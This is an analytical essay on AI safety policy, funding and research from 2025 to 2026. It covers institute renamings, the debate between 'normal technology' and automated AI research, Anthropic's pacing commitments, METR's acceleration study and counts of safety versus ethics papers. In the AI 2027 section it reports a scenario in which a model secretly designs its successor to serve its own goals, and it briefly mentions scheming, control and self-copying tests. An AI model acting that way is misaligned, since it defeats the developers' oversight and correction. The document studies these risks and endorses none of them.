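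In September President Trump announced that the government would call AI "superintelligence", because he thought "artificial" did not describe it properly. The center then received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. At the same meeting Trump spoke in favor of "tremendous self-regulation" by the industry, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate. Officials still took it seriously. On November 13, when every flight in the country was grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary whether AI might be involved. He first reminded the reporter that "We call it 'SI' around here", though Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign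 to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, thought he might have been joking.

The new name is itself a claim about AI's current phase, and a much stronger one than Donelan's. The Associated Press reported that November that the tiny center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). If officials believed the name literally, one would expect them to expand the center, since it tests such systems. A White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally, which raised doubts about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Without publications, outsiders can't tell how the third name has affected the research.

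### Public money for research on present harms

NIST also changed what it asked of outside researchers. The American institute had a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits whose members signed a research agreement. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members in a new version of the agreement. NIST instead asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", in the interest of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. The earlier version had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth. A researcher at a member organization told the magazine that discriminatory systems might now go unchecked. NIST made this change three months before Lutnick renamed the institute, so the renaming did not cause it.

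The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American academic computer science, went further and ended grants that were already running. In April 2025 it announced that it would terminate awards that did not match its priorities, including awards for work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. By late May it had ended more than a thousand. The agency said that its programs should create opportunities for all Americans without favoring some groups, and that research on combating misinformation could be used to restrict protected speech. Sixteen states sued, arguing that the agency was defying instructions from Congress to widen participation in science.

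Many of the thousand terminated grants paid for science education and had nothing to do with AI, so the total does not measure cuts to AI ethics research. Studies of biased algorithms or AI-generated falsehoods were at risk because they concerned bias or falsehoods, whatever technology they examined. The agency made no claim about AI's phase when it explained the terminations. A political dispute over diversity and speech would probably have put such grants at risk even without ChatGPT.

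American spending on AI itself kept growing. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research, although total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In September the NSF launched a center to give researchers more computing power for developing AI (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). Researchers who study discrimination could use that computing power, but the money was not intended for that subject.

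Britain's 2026 budget was similarly weighted toward security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber-defense projects. It also lists £10 million a year for understanding how AI will change jobs, a social question that DSIT's first paper had raised. Even over five years, that would total £50 million, about an eighth of the £415 million for security.

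### Governance grants, 2018 to 2023

Private funders began paying for research on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that direct how people develop and use AI, before governments set up their safety institutes. In one dataset of published grants, the annual total was $0.4 million in 2018 and $1.5 million in 2020. It more than doubled to $3.6 million the following year, nearly tripled to $10.3 million in 2022, and reached $18.4 million in 2023, a 46-fold increase in five years. ChatGPT can explain only part of this increase, because more than half of it came by the end of 2022 and ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year.

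The yearly figures don't support this. Governance grants had already grown about 26-fold by the end of 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. In 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, the grants grew by a factor of 1.8, more slowly than in either of the two previous years.

The starting point for the 46-fold figure is also questionable. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, which works largely on AI policy. That grant alone is three times the total for 2023, so counting it all in 2019 would turn the growth between those years into a steep decline. Spreading it over five years, at $11 million a year, would make the rise much gentler. The figure is therefore best treated as a sign that more small and medium-sized grants were going to governance, not as a measure of how fast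 the field grew.

Britain's initial £100 million, worth about $125 million, was nearly seven times the total of all the governance grants in the dataset for 2023. The comparison is loose because most of the British money went to testing models, not studying policy, but it shows how quickly a ministry could outspend the foundations that had supported the subject until then.

### Loss of control returns, November 2026

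By 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was influencing what ministers said about AI's phase. That May it published a report on whether people would be able to keep overseeing AI systems, along with evidence that models could complete increasingly long cyber tasks on their own. It had also moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government. On November 29 its directors warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

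Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham made a firmer claim in public, saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

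Ministers justified the institute in 2023 partly with a claim about AI's phase, and three years later its research helped a prime minister make a new claim. He had also spoken that weekend to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and companies that depend on AI progress have an interest in how governments describe it. The extra £120 million came a month before his statement, so the statement can't have caused it.

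Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He asked the institute to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Bias and discrimination were not among the four principles, though a regulator could address them under the public good.

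## Normal technology or AI that automates AI research: two accounts of the present

The "tipping point" that Burnham described in November 2026 belongs to one of two competing accounts of AI's current phase. Supporters of that account think AI has begun to automate the research that produces better AI. Their critics think AI is a powerful but normal technology, early in a long process of adoption. Each account combines a claim about the present with a forecast, and each leads to a different list of urgent safety problems.

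### Why organizations might set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the normal-technology account in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They rejected the idea of AI as something like "a separate species" and grouped it with electricity and the internet as a normal technology, so they did not mean that its effects would be small. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

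*AI as Normal Technology* bases its main argument on the difference between what AI can do and what people do with it. Narayanan uses programming as an example in slides of the same title. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and a company turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Some individuals then start making simple apps with it. Eventually people change their habits, and software might become extremely personalized. A better model improves the method at once, but the later steps depend on companies, customers and regulators.

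The 2025 essay illustrates the gap with a program meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital record software, sold the program. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting infections that doctors had already noticed. A more capable model might avoid this mistake, but a hospital would still have to test it on its own patients, train its staff and decide who is responsible for errors.

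Narayanan and Kapoor expected the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. AI reaches customers much faster than electric motors did, since a company can give millions of people a new model overnight. But faster delivery doesn't necessarily shorten the work a hospital has to do to make use of the model.

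### Why resilience comes first

Resilience is a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called it the most neglected defense against AI risks and wrote that it "must become central". They expected highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, careful training by one developer cannot stop people from misusing another developer's model.

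Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows why they want defenses outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, but an email provider can look for suspicious senders and links. The provider's filter also works on messages written by people or by models whose developers took no precautions.

This is a good case for spending more on resilience, though a neglected defense isn't necessarily the most effective one. Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. It offers much less protection against a system that disables the institutions meant to respond, the kind of failure that worries many alignment researchers.

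Kapoor and his co-authors revised the account in two ways in 2026. The 2025 essay had called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, but by November 2026 the first item on their research agenda was measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the next generation of AI. They also criticized people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, they agreed that the years needed for clinical trials are a reason to doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases, but they wanted to know whether drug testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

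A course page from Aalborg University in Denmark summarizes the 2025 essay as saying that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control of AI. The authors now want serious reforms, so that summary no longer describes their position.

The account doesn't settle what to do about present harms. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, pointed out that its argument does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as misinformation and deepfakes. Someone who makes the distraction argument can use the account to question forecasts of catastrophe, but still needs separate evidence about which present harms deserve funding.

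### AI as its own research staff

*AI 2027*, which also appeared in April 2025, is a detailed scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues. It describes a fictional company that uses its AI agents mainly for its own research. By early 2026 the agents make the company's algorithmic progress (better methods, rather than more computing power) 50% faster. In March 2027 a model that outperforms the best human programmers quadruples the pace. By September the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

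Simple arithmetic shows how progress could accelerate this much. Suppose a company's researchers would need 12 months to develop each new model without AI help, but each model they build halves the development time of the next. The first four models would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total would stay below 24 months however many followed.

The result changes if AI cannot speed up some of the work. When AI speeds up a share *a* of a project by a factor *s*, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

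1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

If AI does 70% of the work ten times as fast, the project goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if that 70% took no time at all, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast, so 12 months of work would take 3.6 months. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is about whether some part of research will stay at human speed. Bottlenecks of this size would prevent an explosion, but people would still have far less time to respond to new dangers.

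The automation account makes alignment urgent because each model helps build the next. In *AI 2027*, researchers find evidence that a model has been designing its successor to serve its own goals instead of the company's. If they had missed it, the successor would have inherited the fault. Security is urgent because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, also gets a system that can do AI research. The theft would also remove the lead that might have let the developer slow down. Slower development matters because people need time to find faults, and they have less of it as AI does more of the work.

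*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, draws much the same connection. It rejects their description of AI and concludes that progress on alignment and governance is urgent.

### A laboratory slows its next model

Anthropic made its own claim about AI's current phase in June 2026. *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into periods by how people wrote code. They wrote it themselves until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write entire files. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes co-founder Jack Clark's prediction that AI systems might soon design, build and train their successors on their own.

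The following month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. Those who added comments included Laura Weidinger, lead author of DeepMind's 2021 risk taxonomy, so concern about automated research had reached someone known for work on the social harms of language models.

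By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had decided that spending more on safety was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated November 30, still opposed stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, limit the speed of self-improvement, and create powers to slow the most advanced development.

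Anthropic had also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to safety projects, including work on alignment.

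The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic promised to try 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called 14 days far too short. He assumed that six more generations would separate the start of self-improvement from dangerously capable AI, in which case the waiting periods would add at most 84 days.

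The actual delay might be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, projected that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thought the model slightly underestimated this. Other research at the company would continue in the meantime.

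Lifland wanted governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. He and Amodei both expected AI to automate research, but Lifland thought making superintelligent AI safe would take many years. A claim about AI's current phase can therefore imply that alignment is urgent without implying how long the work will take.

Outsiders had reasons to doubt the company's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A commenter on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. The delay did not obviously reduce investors' support for Anthropic, whose shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according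 to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The transfer of staff is harder to dismiss, because those people had been working on the company's products.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct measurement comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its researchers examined data on models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. If that share is right, the pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times the old one.

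In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the doubling as several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The comparison is loose because the scenario's figures describe progress in methods, while METR measured improvement in the models' performance. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

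In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

AI does best when a computer can check the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make training code run as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold a year later. An experienced person would need four to eight hours for a fourfold speedup.

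Some safety research is measurable in the same way. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can do useful alignment research when people have already defined the failure and found a way to measure it, but it doesn't show that AI can discover a failure nobody has described.

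Choosing what to study is harder to test. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60% about one time in 25, so the best model's advantage over chance is uncertain. When Sarah Wang repeated the test that November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

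Anthropic's own evidence on research judgment looks better. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a poor next step. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better one in 64% of them, up from 51% for a model released six months earlier. Because the test included only moments when people had gone wrong, it can't measure how often the model would have given bad advice when they were right.

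### Two papers that their shadows could not write

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects, using a method they called shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, without access to the paper or its findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, computing power for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

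The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents proposed directions close to those of the original authors, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

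Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The graders might also have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan helped run the study, and its result supports their view that AI has improved much more on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. But the team also included researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute. The main runs used Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and a second test with another company's model produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with newer models.

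These results fit METR's better than they might seem to, because a company can double its pace if agents do most of the engineering while people choose the questions and recognize dead ends. The contrast between the alignment-failure and *TASTE* results also somewhat supports Amodei's case for slowing down. If AI speeds up measurable capability improvements more than it speeds up judgment about safety, safety research may fall behind even though AI is helping with both.

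### What would separate the accounts

By late 2026 Kapoor and Amodei agreed that AI was transformative and improving quickly. Neither thought AI could yet do all of its own research. Kapoor and colleagues included alignment among their defenses. Kapoor and Amodei both wanted independent tests of AI self-improvement.

Repeated shadow evaluations could test where the two accounts still differ. If agents began to produce papers that the original authors would accept, across many questions and without human guidance, the part of research that stays at human speed would be shrinking. METR could then check whether the company's progress kept accelerating after allowing for changes in staff and computing power. If agents kept failing while their scores on checkable tasks rose, a bottleneck in judgment would look more likely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,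 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure, so researchers will need new tests soon.

Success in those tests would not refute everything Narayanan and Kapoor have argued. An AI company faces fewer barriers to adoption than almost any other organization, since it can use its own model the day training finishes. It might automate its research while hospitals still took years to change how they treat patients. Testing the broader claim requires data on how long hospitals and other slow adopters take to turn a new capability into a working service. If that delay fell from years to weeks in heavily regulated fields, it would be strong evidence against the normal-technology account.

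### Staff, grants and new organizations

Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees is the clearest case of people moving to safety work alongside a claim that AI was automating research. Amodei made the claim and ran the company that moved them, so the transfer could have happened without his public essay persuading anyone. METR started its study in August, before his September essay committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators, so the essay can't have caused the study. Both may have come from the same concern inside the company.

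The normal-technology account first changed the work of Narayanan and Kapoor, who proposed it. In 2025 they wrote that their essay's unexpected influence had led them to spend more time on AI's medium-term future and less on its present effects. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). It plans to measure progress toward self-improvement, AI's benefits and harms, and labor-market disruption, and to propose ways to strengthen institutions and resilience. The founders present this agenda as a consequence of their account, so STABL is a direct example of a claim about AI's current phase shaping a research program, though the program is so far mostly a plan.

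Public grants fit the two agendas but are weaker evidence of influence. Britain's systemic-safety program fits the resilience agenda but opened before Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay. The Alignment Project opened three months after *AI 2027*, but the institute behind it had planned to study loss of control since 2023.

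## What counts of papers and grants show

Counting published papers is one way to find out whether the thousands of researchers who had no part in funders' and companies' decisions also changed their subjects. A funder's stated reasons or a company's announcement can explain only a single grant or transfer of staff. Silva and Oduro counted 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Machine-learning conferences accepted 76.5% of the papers, language-processing conferences 21.1% and three ethics conferences 2.5%.

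### How a language model sorted the papers

Silva and Oduro used a language model to read the titles and abstracts in two passes. In the first, a DeepSeek model put each paper into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety in the narrow sense, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They told it to choose ethics or safety when it was unsure, because the second pass could remove a paper that didn't belong but couldn't recover one the first had dropped. This left 8,374 papers. In the second pass, another version of the model scored how central ethics or safety was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. They discarded every paper that scored 1, which left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

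To check the labels, they ran samples through a model from a different family. In the first pass, the two models agreed on whether to keep 98% of the papers. In the second, they agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough. That sounds good, but it is the weakest of the main checks. Most papers pass this test, so two models would often agree even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

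κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Kappa was 0.89 for the first pass but only 0.46 for the second. Observed agreement in the second pass was 0.85, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 0.72. Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when one answer dominates, was 0.79.

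Based on these figures, the second model would have kept about 90% of the papers, while the first kept 77%. The models therefore differed mainly in strictness, which affects the totals more than the trend. Safety's share of papers also rose in much the same pattern whether or not the marginal papers removed in the second pass are counted. One of the two researchers read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed about centrality and agreed with the study's model on 29. This is reassuring, although an outside reader would have been better, and nobody checked for papers on which both models made the same mistake.

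### Growth in number and in share

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
| Safety's share | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| Ethics' share | 4.6% | 6.0% | 1.3 times |

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew 38-fold because the conferences grew about 2.9-fold and safety's share of accepted papers grew about 13-fold. If safety had kept its 2020 share, the conferences would have accepted about 99 safety papers in 2025 instead of 1,282. Ethics also grew faster than the conferences. At its 2020 share, it would have had about 923 papers in 2025 instead of 1,213.

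Safety papers increased most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 (1.5%) to 580 (4.0%). In a separate count of three large machine-learning conferences, their share rose by almost the same amount, from 1.5% to 4.2%, and was 8.3% at the two conferences held in 2026 before the count. That count used a similar DeepSeek model and nearly the same four classes, so it is a weak check on the definitions. A keyword search of preprints, which didn't rely on a language model to classify papers, found 890 safety papers from 2023 and 2,191 from 2024.

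By 2025, 4.2% of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences were on ethics and 6.4% were on safety. Silva and Oduro write that ethics "fell" to 4.2% there, but their totals give an average of 4.1% over the six years, so any fall was from a temporary peak. Across all ten conferences, the two fields' combined share rose from 5.1% to 12.4%. Safety's extra share therefore came from papers that would otherwise have belonged to neither field, not from ethics.

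This is strong evidence against the idea that safety grew by shrinking ethics, at least at these conferences. Ethics might still have grown faster if some of the people who took up safety had chosen ethics instead. A count of papers can't test that, and it doesn't measure money or officials' attention, which the distraction argument is also about.

The total for ethics also combines very different subjects. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers were about privacy. The number of fairness papers is a better measure of whether discrimination is being neglected. Fairness stayed near 40% of all ethics papers, so it grew about as fast as ethics research overall.

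### What safety researchers published

Three subjects made up 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability had 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, had 422, and alignment training, which includes RLHF, had 398.

Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about the subjects closest to the catastrophes that companies and governments cite. Fourteen dealt with scheming and deception (models hiding what they are trying to do). Eleven tested for dangerous capabilities, two were about control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to), and one was about biological risk. Silva and Oduro conclude that the risks behind the field's public case are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output".

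That conclusion is right for these conferences but depends partly on how the papers were sorted. Each paper was counted under one main subject, so a paper on tricking a model into giving advice about weapons would probably count as red-teaming. In the separate count of three conferences, about 4% of safety papers fell into the same four categories, including 55 on dangerous-capability tests, although that count also covered 2019 and part of 2026. Much of this work also appears outside conferences. For example, the British institute published its tests of whether models can copy themselves in its own report.

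The mix of safety papers at these conferences changed as their number grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The share about understanding models fell from 56% to about a third, while the share about attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematics of idealized agents, fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other safety work grew. The number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same, with six in 2020 and eight in 2025.

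### Evidence from models and evidence from people

Papers in the two fields also use different kinds of evidence. A paper can use several kinds, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Studies of people | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Data from participants | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Audits of a system | 4.9% | 0.4% |
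| Evidence from systems in use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Attacks on a model | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 2.2% | 37.6% |

Ethics researchers are far more likely than safety researchers to study people and working products, but most of them also rely on automated metrics. Fewer than one ethics paper in twenty used evidence from a deployed system, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital algorithm. Safety researchers are partly justified in using so little of this evidence, because some of the disasters they study haven't happened. But millions of people already use chatbots with safeguards, so researchers could examine how those safeguards work in ordinary use.

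Silva and Oduro also found that 78% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. This gap is partly due to the definition of harm, which did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore be counted as mentioning no harm to people.

### The argument about race

Silva and Oduro made these counts to test an argument about whom AI safety protects. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity and defines everyone else, Black people in particular, against him. Silva and Oduro think AI companies do something similar when they define safety as preventing weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and so decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Of the company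 safety frameworks they discuss, only Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discrimination.

The researchers said which results would contradict their argument, such as research on race spreading through the machine-learning and language conferences alongside safety research. The results mostly supported their argument. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers across both fields that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55% appeared at the three small ethics conferences.

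The most persuasive evidence concerns harm caused by safety measures. Several papers found that toxic-language filters or alignment training harmed speakers of African American English and other racialized users. The researchers presented these safeguard failures as ethics issues, so someone who reads only safety papers could easily miss them.

The near absence of race from safety papers is weaker evidence, because the sorting rules sent most work on social bias in language models to ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and point to two other measures, the papers' vocabulary and where they were published. But they gave the model each paper's class before asking it about vocabulary, which could have influenced its answers but not the data on place of publication.

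The counts also can't explain why safety papers leave race out, because that question is about history and values. Silva and Oduro connect the omission to the field's intellectual origins, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace to eugenics. But a division of labor between two fields could produce the same numbers, since most safety papers don't mention harm to any social group. Silva and Oduro argue that harms are classed as catastrophe or bias according to who is harmed, not how severe the harm is. If they are right, the division of labor also needs explaining.

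### What a broader definition changes

Roytburg and Miller found that the fields of AI safety and AI ethics were almost equal in size. Of the 6,442 papers they counted, 44.6% were purely about safety, 45.9% were purely about ethics and 9.5% were mixed. Silva and Oduro counted almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the same six years.

Most of this difference comes from the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that both studies collected. Silva and Oduro put 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers in ethics, but only 27% of their safety papers in safety. They labeled another 31% of the safety papers as reliability and 32% as general machine learning, often because the papers used words such as "safe" or "conservative" in another sense. A broad definition therefore makes the field look larger, and probably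 makes its rise look less sudden, because robustness was already an established subject in 2020.

Roytburg and Miller also had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, because the official proceedings were not yet available. Those two conferences supplied 43% of Silva and Oduro's papers for that year, so Roytburg and Miller's broader study missed much of the latest growth. Its keywords could also put papers in the wrong category. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper on bias in hiring might count as mixed just because its abstract mentioned testing.

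Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who worked with whom. They linked authors who had written papers together and found that 83.1% of these ties stayed within one field. This figure needs care because 51% of the authors in the network had published in both fields or written mixed papers. They also found that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. These percentages are consistent with the overall figure. If there were 100 ties within safety, there would be 36 between the fields and 77 within ethics, so 177 of 213 ties, or 83.1%, would be within one field.

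The figures add up without a mixed group, so Roytburg and Miller apparently left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. The separation is still real, because only about half of these ties would have been within the same field if authors had chosen partners regardless of field.

Roytburg and Miller's evidence that a few people connect the two fields is less convincing. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few authors having many collaborators, which has little to do with the divide between the fields.

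Researchers who don't work together can still study similar things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and found that the two sets had become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. Researchers in both fields now worry about models nobody understands, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but they approach these problems differently. An ethics researcher may want an explanation of a model's behavior that helps a rejected applicant appeal, while a safety researcher may want one that helps an engineer monitor the model.

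Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of the convergence may come from AI writing tools, which make papers sound alike. They also took all their ethics papers from two ethics conferences, while about two-thirds of Silva and Oduro's appeared at machine-learning and language conferences. The comparison therefore leaves out the ethics researchers who publish closest to safety researchers.

### Papers before 2020

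For earlier years, the best available count is by Juric and colleagues, who searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019. They included ethics and policy in AI safety, so their total can't be used to compare safety research with ethics research. They found a significant increase in activity from 2015, driven mostly by research on interpreting and explaining models. Ethics research had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010, but there was little policy research before 2018. There were few papers on reward hacking or interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a running system), which are among the subjects most closely related to loss of control.

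Juric and colleagues counted papers, not shares, and they acknowledge that a rising number of journals and conferences could have inflated the trend.

Their count is unreliable for the 1980s and early 1990s. They adjusted each search until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant, and left out subjects for which they couldn't reach that level. One was verifiability, which would have covered much of the work on checking expert systems. So a low count for those years doesn't mean that researchers were ignoring safety.

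### Where the recorded money went

Grants are harder to count than papers because nobody publishes a complete list. In 2026 one person compiled a dataset of 323 events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including new organizations, publications and 79 grants worth about $764 million. Philanthropic funders gave about $415 million of this, governments $339 million and a fund associated with AI companies $9 million.

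The compiler compared the grants for each research area with the number of preprints about it and concluded that money and papers almost never coincide. Interpretability had only about $1 million in recorded grants but 37 times as many papers per grant dollar as the field's average. Governance had a lot of money but relatively few papers. Tests of models' capabilities had no recorded grants before 2024 and received nearly all of their $96.7 million in 2024 and 2025.

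*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* points out that researchers usually need money before they can start. They can't have produced hundreds of interpretability papers with $1 million, so companies and universities must have paid for most of the work in ways the dataset doesn't record. The compiler also kept investments separate from grants because investors expect a return, so the grant total leaves out the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability company. Including that sum would raise the recorded money for interpretability 49-fold and turn its surplus of papers into a small shortage. The mismatch between money and papers therefore applies to published grants and may not hold for research funding as a whole.

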